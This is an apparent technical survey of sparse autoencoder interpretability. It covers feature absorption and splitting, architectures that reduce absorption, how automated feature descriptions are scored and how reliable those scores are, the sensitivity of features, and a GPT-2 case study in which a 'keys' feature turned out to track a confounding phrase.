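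An SAE of this size has features for many individual words, so feature 1085 is unsurprising, but it also appears to carry the information that "short" begins with S. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510, so a search for S features would probably miss it. However, it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as feature 6510 fires on other S words. The amount of the S direction that a feature adds is its activation multiplied by this cosine similarity, so feature 1085 adds about as much of the S direction on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words.

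To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers ablated the active features one at a time at the token "short". Ablating feature 1085 lowered the model's score for S, relative to the average for the other letters, by more than 6. The effect of every other active feature was well below 0.5.

There is an obvious objection to this result. Ablating feature 1085 might remove the identity of the word, in which case the model would fail because it no longer knew what it was spelling. So Chanin and colleagues ran a second ablation, in which they first took the S direction out of the feature. If v is the feature's direction and p is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the remainder is

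v′ = v − (v·p)p

Ablating only this remainder had no significant effect, so nearly all of the original effect came from the small part of feature 1085 that points along the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over the direction of a more general one and the general feature stops firing on the specific case. Feature 6510 detects words that begin with S, except "short" and perhaps some others.

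Feature 6510's strongest examples could not have shown that it misses "short", because they fit "words that begin with S" and "words that begin with S, except 'short'" equally well. Finding the exception requires a list of S words from another source.

In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name the wrong letter. They set the feature for the correct letter to zero and raised the feature for a randomly chosen letter to its average activation on words that begin with that letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but the model switched completely to the new letter for some words and was unaffected for others. Absorption would produce this unevenness, since zeroing the correct letter's feature does nothing on a word where it was already off, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

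### Why sparsity leads to absorption

Suppose a model represents "begins with S" as a direction g and the word "short" as a perpendicular direction h, both of length 1. Since "short" begins with S, h never appears without g. The activation vector x is then g for other S words and g + h for "short".

A readable SAE would have one feature for g and another for h, and both would fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues compare this with a range of alternatives, using a number δ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption). The two features have these encoder and decoder vectors:

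w₁ = g − δh,  v₁ = g

w₂ = h,  v₂ = h + δg

On any other S word, x = g, so the activations are f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0, and the SAE rebuilds g exactly. On "short", x = g + h, which gives

f₁ = 1 − δ,  f₂ = 1

x̂ = (1 − δ)g + (h + δg) = g + h

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, but the activations on "short" add up to 2 − δ. The sparsity penalty is therefore lowest at δ = 1, where the general feature does not activate on "short" and the word's own feature has the direction g + h.

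This proof makes absorption look slightly cheaper than it usually is, because v₂ gets longer as δ increases. If the SAE keeps its directions at length 1, f₂ has to grow to √(1 + δ²) to compensate, and the activations on "short" add up to

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises, so the conclusion holds. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same inequality for activations of any size. It also shows that a TopK SAE has a similar incentive despite having no sparsity penalty. With full absorption, "short" takes one of the K places instead of two, so the SAE can use the other to reconstruct something else.

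The algebra shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training leads to it. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues built a toy model with four perpendicular true features in a 50-dimensional space. The first was present in 25% of the activation vectors and each of the others in 5%. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly.

The researchers then made the second true feature occur only together with the first, still in 5% of cases, and changed nothing else. The SAE feature for the first now fired only when the second was absent, and the SAE feature for the second had a direction that combined both. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly. Absorption lowers the average number of active SAE features for the related pair from 0.30 to 0.25, and this small reduction was enough for the SAE to learn it.

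Real features vary in strength, so the researchers also varied the strength of the first true feature slightly. The table shows some of the resulting activations.

| Strength of the general true feature | Strength of the specific true feature | Activation of the general SAE feature | Activation of the specific SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
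| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific SAE feature contains a fixed mixture of the two directions, so it can't adjust one without the other. The general SAE feature makes up the difference by firing weakly. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the specific true feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so the hierarchy doesn't have to be strict. Partial absorption may also explain some weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. The input may clearly match the feature's pattern even though the feature fires weakly, because another feature already represents most of that pattern.

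Some later work uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite effect. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when an SAE will replace separate features for, say, apple, banana and pear with a single feature for fruit. Suppose that k of the specific concepts are present at once, that each differs from the general direction by a component of length α, and that every active feature costs λ. Separate features cost λk. A single general feature costs λ, plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

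λ > α²k / (k − 1)

A token holds only one word, so k = 1, and the general feature on its own never gives a lower loss. This calculation therefore doesn't explain the gaps in first-letter features. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish their notion from the one Chanin and colleagues measure.

### Splitting and the absorption rate

A feature can also miss words because of feature splitting, where several features share the pattern. In one of the layer-0 SAEs, feature 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case l and feature 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital L. Each has poor recall for the letter, but together they cover it, and both are easy to find. Chanin and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a problem, since two features may be more useful than one for some purposes.

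They detect splitting with sparse probes, adding one feature at a time and counting it as part of the split if it raises the F1 by more than 0.03. For L in this SAE, the second feature raised the F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01, so any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 would have given much the same answer. Splitting was more common in SAEs with a low L0.

The absorption rate counts what remains after allowing for splitting. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues proceed as follows:

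1. Find the main feature for the letter, together with any features that split it.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires. If there are more than 200, take a random 200 and estimate the total from them.
3. Estimate how much ablating each active feature would change the model's answer, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablating them one by one.
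4. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest harmful effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at examples, but report that the results are not very sensitive to them. The cosine threshold mainly screens out features unrelated to the letter, and the researchers expect any value between 0 and 0.05 to work. The lead, set at 1.0, could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0.

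Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including some trained for the study on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more features and in those with a lower L0. Changing the size or sparsity of an SAE can therefore reduce absorption but not eliminate it.

Chanin and colleagues think their absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It excludes words where the main feature still fires weakly, as in partial absorption, and words where two or more features share the letter direction and none dominates. The rate also covers only layers 0 to 17. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it answers, so ablating a feature at the word has little effect.

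The test also counts every word in the vocabulary equally, but common words are probably more likely to have features of their own. If so, the general feature misses a larger share of S words in running text than in the vocabulary.

Absorption only partly explains the low recall, as Chanin and colleagues say. Some missed words have no dominant feature in place of the general one.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a cheaper criterion that works at every layer. A feature counts as absorbing a word if its cosine similarity with the probe is at least 0.025 and it supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction:

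fᵢ(x)(vᵢ·p) / (x·p) ≥ 0.4

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) revised the absorption metric after finding cases that the original had missed. Their version also detects partial absorption and absorption by several features together, but it no longer checks whether the model uses the first-letter direction. Absorption rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

A low absorption rate can also be misleading. In the first release of the benchmark, plain ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than others. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, the ReLU SAEs had the most. The researchers believe the earlier ReLU SAEs had scored well because many of their features never fired.

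### Architectures that reduce absorption

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange the features in a fixed order and train several nested groups to reconstruct x at the same time. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone, the main part of the loss is

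‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over several values of m

For Gemma-2-2B, the values of m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features have to give a reasonably good reconstruction on their own, so they tend to represent general properties. If "begins with S" is among them and the feature for "short" comes later, the "begins with S" feature still has to fire on "short", because the smaller reconstructions don't include the "short" feature and would otherwise lack the S direction.

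On the first-letter task, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number on each token. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

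Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption outside spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one that fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own features, and the corresponding female-words feature no longer fired on them. This is only one example, but it shows that a larger SAE can have a worse feature for a general pattern than a smaller one. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had a feature for "Lily", but its feature for female names still fired on "Lily".

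On *SAEBench*, the absorption scores of most designs got clearly worse as the number of features rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, while those of Matryoshka SAEs got only slightly worse. But nearly all of this evidence comes from first letters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage in experiments on board games, where researchers know the true features. Researchers have begun to test more widely, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter benchmark to families of concepts.

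Matryoshka SAEs are also more prone to feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few features lowers its reconstruction error by mixing correlated concepts into the same feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrate this in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single feature on data in which a general concept was present 25% of the time, and a specific one accompanied it in a fifth of those cases. The feature should have learned only the general concept, but its direction also had a component along the specific one, about a quarter as large.

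This fault, called feature hedging, gets worse as an SAE shrinks, whereas absorption gets worse as it grows. The innermost group of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a small SAE, so the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso got a better balance by adjusting how much each nested group counts in the loss, but both faults remained. They also found some hedging in every ordinary SAE they tested, even with 65,536 features. A low absorption rate is therefore not enough to show that a feature is clean.

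C²R instead adds a penalty to an existing design. The penalty applies to pairs of features with similar directions and grows when the SAE divides activity between the two across a batch of tokens. On SAEs with 65,536 features for Gemma-2-2B, it reduced both absorption and splitting without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs still had the lowest absorption, though they reconstructed less accurately. Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty discourages absorption only under a certain condition, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. They also warn that it may suppress distinct features that have similar directions.

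In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the SAE by assigning features to parents and allowing a feature to fire only when its parent does. In full absorption, a "short" feature fires while the "begins with S" feature stays off. This couldn't happen if "short" were a child of "begins with S". Training periodically moves inactive features to new parents, so researchers don't have to specify the tree.

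Cao and colleagues tested SAEs with about 24,000 features on GPT-2 small, an older and smaller model, at L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations more accurately than either. With about 6,000 features, they had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which also aims to capture hierarchies, reconstructed the activations best of all but had more absorption than TopK SAEs.

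The Tree SAE's rule prevents a feature's own descendants from firing in its place, but a "short" feature can still absorb the S direction if training puts it on another branch. The rule also makes a child's activity depend on its parent's without ensuring that their meanings are related. In one Tree SAE, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly wherever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. Cao and colleagues found this pair by searching for features that fire together, and argue for also checking whether both directions help to reconstruct the more specific concept. Many features in Tree SAEs never fire, which the researchers attribute to the rigid structure.

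### Finding missed cases without a word list

Few patterns come with a complete list of examples. Nobody can list every deceptive sentence, but recall matters more for a feature used to monitor for deception than for a first-letter feature. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption may leave a trace in the SAE's weights, because it affects the encoder and decoder differently. In the calculation above, the general feature's encoder vector points partly away from "short", while its decoder vector is unchanged.

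A researcher could use this to look for features that share some of the general feature's direction, and then read the texts where they fire and the general feature doesn't. This would only produce candidates, since the encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons. It would also miss any case that no related feature picks up. To estimate recall, a researcher still needs examples from outside the SAE, such as texts that a language model writes to fit a feature's label.

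## Human and machine judgements of what a feature detects

A test built from texts that fit a feature's label is only as reliable as the label. An SAE can have a million features, far too many for people to examine, so another language model usually writes the labels. Researchers then score each label by how well a judge, usually also a language model, can use it to predict when the feature fires.

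### How a model writes a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach for neurons. They had GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and write a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons.

Later work applied the method to SAE features. A 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI describes putting marks around the active tokens in each text. In one set of examples, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a good description would mention idioms. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave 40 such texts per feature, each 32 tokens long, to the open model Llama 3.1 70B and listed how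 strongly the marked tokens activated the feature. They estimated the cost at about $200 per million features.

The choice of example texts affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples often produces a specific description that doesn't cover weaker activations, while using examples from the whole range can produce one too vague to be useful. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that a model wrote each label from ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, which showed the model some of what to exclude. Some labels were still bad, so they had to relabel the top 200 features in their comparisons of datasets.

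### Simulation and detection

To score an explanation, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the neuron. Given the explanation and a text, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

Detection is a simpler task, in which the judge reads the description and a few texts and says which ones activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should work as a yes-or-no classifier, because a feature is inactive on almost all text and most of its variation is in whether it activates at all. Detection is also much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, and about $200,000 with earlier methods.

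Either score can be high for a bad description. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The table shows how each would score in an invented test with ten 20-token texts. It assumes that the feature is either on or off, that "stop" appears at most once per text, and that the judge applies the description perfectly. The detection score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on activating texts and its accuracy on the others.

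| Five activating texts | Five other texts | Too broad: simulation | Too broad: detection | Too narrow: simulation | Too narrow: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest, all with "don't stop" | Random, without "stop" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three with "don't stop", two with "won't stop" | Random, without "stop" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Three with "don't stop", two with "won't stop" | "Stop" in other phrases, such as "bus stop" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

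In the first row, both wrong descriptions get full marks from both scoring methods. The narrow description loses marks only when the activating texts are varied, and the broad one only when the non-activating texts include near misses. The choice of texts therefore matters more here than the choice of scoring method. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision and suggests using texts that activate similar features instead.

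The standard simulation test resembles the first row, using five of the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "2000 and 2001". Random texts so rarely contain "2001" that this half-wrong explanation would usually get a perfect score. They also tested 300 real explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on only 64% of the test cases that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the cases on which the neurons fired. Among these explanations, the simulation score had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1).

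### How much the test itself affects the score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far scores change when the features stay the same. They varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the description's wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did, for every score and both models they tested. For simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

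Detection was the most stable score overall, but the ten features that scored highest on it in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores barely changed between draws, so they didn't reveal this. A researcher who selects a few features for their high scores should therefore score them again on new texts.

A judge may also be able to score well without a good description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a variant of detection called fuzzing, in which the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. The tests came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their descriptions and scores. The program that built the tests put an average of 3.6 marks on the non-activating texts and 1.9 on the activating ones. A rule that only counted marks,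 and was given the number in the non-activating texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 500 features of GPT-2 small, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges, which read the descriptions.

The judges probably weren't using this clue much, because the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B barely changed when Chen rebuilt the tests without it. Chen concludes that the level of a score is weak evidence about the description, but doesn't claim that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Judges can be checked by giving them another feature's description. In a simulation test on newly cut texts, one commercial model averaged a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Such a gap shows that the judge is using the description, but not that the SAE has found anything the studied model uses, since SAEs with random feature directions also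 score close to trained ones.

### Measuring sensitivity without a description

EleutherAI also asked a model to write texts that fit a description, then checked whether the feature fired on them. For a significant fraction of descriptions, the feature didn't fire. This could mean that the description left out something important, that the model wrote poor texts, or that the feature misses cases it should cover.

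Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, remove the first of these explanations by leaving out the description. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect 15 texts that activate the feature from a sample of 2 million tokens. Ten are the strongest examples, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each text keeps ten tokens on either side of the active one.
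2. Show these texts to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for new ones that keep what the examples have in common and vary only in the ways that the examples vary. The researchers use ten new texts per feature.
3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the feature's sensitivity, which is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

For a feature that activates on "watermelon", GPT-4.1-mini might write about a watermelon-eating contest. In early trials, Tian and colleagues added automatically generated descriptions of features to the prompt, but the resulting texts were less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

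Sensitivity is similar to recall, but it measures how reliably a feature fires on texts like its own examples, and those examples may cover only part of the pattern a researcher cares about. The feature for words that begin with a lower-case l could have perfect sensitivity while missing every word that begins with a capital L. Ten texts are also too few to reveal a rare exception, so a feature for words beginning with S that misses only "short" would nearly always score 1.

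The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features from the Gemma Scope collection, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of 10,000 randomly chosen features, 2,061 met the study's criteria, and 1,347 of those had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. These features look well understood by the usual standard, but 82 of them fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

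Tian and colleagues write that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The 82 features are about 6% of the group, though, so most features with high interpretability scores did well. Chance could account for some of the 82. If the texts were independent, a feature that fires on 80% of suitable texts would still fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. It would fire on two or fewer less than 0.01% of the time, so the 23 features are much harder to explain by chance.

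Eight features with interpretability scores over 0.9 fired on none of their new texts. Three of these may have failed to fire because their texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, which left no earlier context. In about 30% of all the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the first word meant to activate the feature. Most of these texts still activated the feature, but failures were more common among them than among the rest.

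Sensitivity correlated only weakly with interpretability scores (0.24), and hardly at all with how often a feature fired. Tian and colleagues read examples of features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores and found that the features mostly made sense, so they attribute the low scores to noise in the automated scoring.

### Wider SAEs have less sensitive features

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. At a given size, SAEs with a higher L0 had more sensitive features. Both trends remained when the researchers adjusted for how often features fired.

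Sensitivity also fell as SAE size increased in all seven designs tested from *SAEBench*. Absorption causes some missed texts but probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because sensitivity also fell in Matryoshka SAEs, which are much less prone to absorption.

These averages leave out many features. The study excluded features with fewer than 15 activating texts in the sample, and those that failed to activate on more than 10% of their own examples after the texts were shortened. Without the second rule, a feature that activates only with a long context would seem insensitive because the new texts are short. In Gemma Scope, the filters removed 51% of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million.

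The results therefore describe fairly common features that work with little context, which are a minority in the largest SAEs. The filters also removed more features from the larger SAEs, which makes it harder to compare sizes. The decline persisted when the researchers changed the 90% cutoff, so the filter is less likely to have caused it, but this check doesn't show how sensitive the excluded features are.

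### A blind check of the missed texts

A low sensitivity score is fair only if the texts that fail to activate the feature resemble its examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people judge 102 items. Each item showed several texts that activate a feature, plus one new text whose origin the annotators did not know. They rated the new text as indistinguishable from the examples, closely related, weakly related or unrelated.

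In 62 items, GPT-4.1-mini had written the new text for the feature, but the text did not activate it. In 24 positive controls, the new text was another real example that did activate the feature. In the other 16 items, which were negative controls, it was a text written for a different, randomly chosen feature. All the features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9, because low sensitivity is most surprising in such features.

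Annotators rated 79% of the missed texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They called only one of the 62 missed texts unrelated. They rated 96% of the positive controls as indistinguishable or closely related, and all of the negative controls as weakly related or unrelated.

The controls make this much more convincing than reading a few failures would be. Annotators who called everything similar would have failed the negative control, and very strict ones would have failed the positive control. But the sample is small, with only 24 real examples, so the 83% result for those is compatible with a true rate of about 64% to 93%. The 79% for missed texts is compatible with about 67% to 87%. The test can rule out that most of the missed texts were bad, but it can't show that they were as good as real examples.

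At least one of the annotators was also an author. Hiding the origin of each text reduces the risk of bias, though an author may still recognise a generated text by its style. The study does not report how often annotators agreed with each other. Including generated texts that did activate the feature would also have helped. If annotators had rated those more highly than the missed ones, some of the misses would probably be due to GPT-4.1-mini.

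Such ratings have limits, even in a large sample. Suppose the examples all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", GPT-4.1-mini writes "can't stop", and the feature does not activate. A person would probably call the new text indistinguishable from the examples, but the feature may simply represent something narrower than what the person sees. The miss still matters to anyone who planned to use the feature to detect the broader pattern.

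### Agreement between people and models

Model judges are useful only if their judgements roughly match people's. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 100 features from RouteSAE, an SAE that draws on several layers of a model. Both saw the texts that activated each feature, classified the feature as low-level (tied to particular words), high-level (tied to longer patterns) or undiscernible, and scored the consistency of its examples from 1 to 5.

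GPT-4o and the annotators put nearly the same share of features in each category, and most of their scores differed by less than 2 points. Shi and colleagues call this strong agreement, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than that suggests. Two judges can each call half the features low-level without choosing the same half. RouteSAE's average score was above 4.4 out of 5, and if both judges give mostly 4s and 5s, their scores will nearly always differ by less than 2 points, even if they disagree about which features are better.

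One of the published examples also suggests that GPT-4o's explanations need checking. GPT-4o described a feature as responding to words such as "each", "neither", "all" and "both", and found no examples that deviated from this description. But the three contexts printed below the explanation highlight "next", "on" and "onto", all in phrases about moving on to something.

Cohen's kappa is a better measure because it compares judgements item by item and corrects for chance:

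κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. If both approve 90% of features, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa for ordinary text rather than SAE features. The best models agreed with human ratings 79% of the time, but kappa between people and models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44.

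In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 SAE features were. They agreed on whether an interpretation passed for 92.5% of the features, with a kappa of 0.83. An automated score matched one researcher's judgements on 38 features and the other's on 37. The researchers agreed less about how to label certain relations (70%, with a kappa of 0.58). Their agreement on pass-or-fail judgements is good, but judging a proposed interpretation is easier than labelling texts without knowing what the feature is supposed to mean.

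Jin and colleagues had three annotators repeat a model judge's task of predicting activations for 30 features. The annotators matched GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of predictions, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. If most predictions are easy, differences between features' scores depend on the few hard ones, so the annotators and the model can match on nearly all predictions and still disagree about which features are good.

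In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested features without using descriptions. They showed a judge five texts, four of which activate a feature, and asked the judge to find the one that doesn't. On 56 features from a small model, the human judges, who were again the authors, succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The features that were easy for people were mostly easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, with a correlation of 0.84. Two people's results had a correlation of 0.87 on 40 features, though with only three to five trials per feature.

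Human accuracy at finding the odd one out had a correlation of only 0.50 with detection scores for the same features. This is partly because finding the odd one out depends on whether the examples have something in common, while detection also depends on whether the description captures it. Neither task shows whether the feature fires on every input that fits the pattern.

### What hand labels need

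Hand labels can test a feature only if raters judge whether each text shows the pattern without knowing whether the feature fired. Highlighting the tokens where it fired reveals this, and also leads raters to look for a reason why those tokens belong together. Fixing a written definition of the pattern before anyone looks at activations keeps it from drifting towards whatever the feature responds to. It also helps if the raters have no stake in the result.

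The texts being judged should include random ones as well as those that activate the feature, strongly or weakly. For a rare pattern, researchers also need to add cases from another source, such as a keyword search, and correct the precision for the pattern's real frequency.

Some of the texts without the pattern should closely resemble texts that have it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested feature descriptions using pairs of similar texts in which only one text activated the feature. Three annotators read the description and tried to pick that text, without being told which feature it was or which method had produced the description. With the best method's descriptions, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 features out of 50, where guessing would give 25. A test of hand labels could use the same kind of pairs without the description.

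At least two people should label the same texts independently, and the study should report their kappa along with the number of texts. Estimating a rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 texts, four times the number of missed texts in Tian and colleagues' check. Kappa also indicates how closely a feature can be expected to match the labels. If two careful raters reach a kappa of only 0.6 on a pattern such as deception, a feature that disagrees with one rater about as often as the other rater does may be doing no worse than that other rater.

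## A feature for "keys" that predicted errors in GPT-2

When a task has one correct answer, a program can check the model's answers without raters, and researchers can then search for features that match the model's errors. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features that fire more when GPT-2 small answers wrongly. Their best feature passed a strict statistical test and had a label that suggested an explanation, but it was responding to one phrase in the prompts.

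### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task. The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "After Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom gave a ball to", and should continue it with "Anna", the indirect object. One simple method is to find all the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

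Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 prompts of this kind from four sentence templates, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects, such as "a drink", "a book" and "the keys". They let the model continue each prompt and counted the continuation as correct if its first word was the right name. The model was correct on 239 prompts and wrong on 61, an accuracy of 79.7%.

This measure is stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used. They compared only the two names and found that the model gave the right one a higher probability 99.3% of the time, although the right name's probability averaged just 49%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scoring counts "the driver" as a failure after "gave the keys to", even though that continuation doesn't mix up the two people. Some of the 61 failures may therefore be sensible sentences.

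### The search for features of failure

For each prompt, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran the activations entering layer 8 through a public SAE with 24,576 features and averaged each feature over the last three tokens. They then compared every feature's activations on failures and successes, using Cohen's d and Welch's t-test:

t = (mean on failures − mean on successes) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s and n are the standard deviation and size of each group. The p-value, calculated from t, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature were unrelated to failure.

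After correction for multiple testing, 146 features were significant. Feature 17,491 ranked first, with a d of 2.93. Its mean activation was 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes, a 56-fold difference. Its automatically generated label on Neuronpedia, which has a score of 96 out of 100, describes it as references to cryptographic keys and key management.

The feature fired on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. As a detector of failure, it therefore has

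precision = 42 / (42 + 3) = 93.3%

recall = 42 / 61 = 68.9%

F1 = 84 / (84 + 3 + 19) = 0.79

A feature that fired at random would have a precision of about 20%, the share of prompts that failed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi initially proposed that the model has a direction for cryptographic keys and that ordinary keys activate it by mistake, which disrupts the search for the right name.

### The phrase behind the feature

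The phrase "the keys" occurred in 45 of the 300 prompts. The feature fired on those and barely activated on the rest. The model failed on 42 of the 45 (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). No other object had a failure rate above 16.2%. The feature's precision is the failure rate on prompts with "the keys", and its recall is the share of all failures that occurred on those prompts.

Based on the published averages, the feature's mean activation when it fired works out to about 14.9 on failures and 14.5 on successes, though it fired on only three successes. So nearly all of the 56-fold difference comes from how often "the keys" occurs in each group. A variable equal to 1 on prompts with "the keys" and 0 on all others would have a d of 2.91, almost the same as the feature's.

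A confound is something that occurs together with a pattern and could itself be what a feature responds to. Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged activations over the last three tokens of each prompt, which made this confound easy to pick up. In a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", these are "the", "keys" and "to", so the object makes up a third of the average.

The label is doubtful too. The tokens that the feature promotes most in the model's output include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate these with cryptography, but they also complete the words "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "keybinding". The feature may simply represent the word "key" in any sense. In that case, the model didn't mistake one kind of key for another, and the initial explanation has no basis.

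The result may also be specific to these prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they took their eight objects from Wang and colleagues' lists. But the templates in *Interpretability in the Wild* introduce the object with "a", and "a keys" would be ungrammatical.

### Ablation, raw activations and new prompts

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested their explanation in three ways. First, they ablated feature 17,491 at every token of the 45 prompts with "the keys". Accuracy should have risen if the feature caused the failures, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. A difference of one prompt is too small to show whether ablation makes the model worse, but the result does show that removing this feature doesn't repair the answers.

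The feature could still be part of the cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that several features may share the effect, or that the damage may happen in an earlier layer. The first explanation is plausible because the next nine features had d values between 2.66 and 2.90 and probably respond to the same phrase, so ablating one would leave the others in place. Two useful tests would be to ablate all ten together, and to add their directions to prompts about other objects to see whether the model starts to fail.

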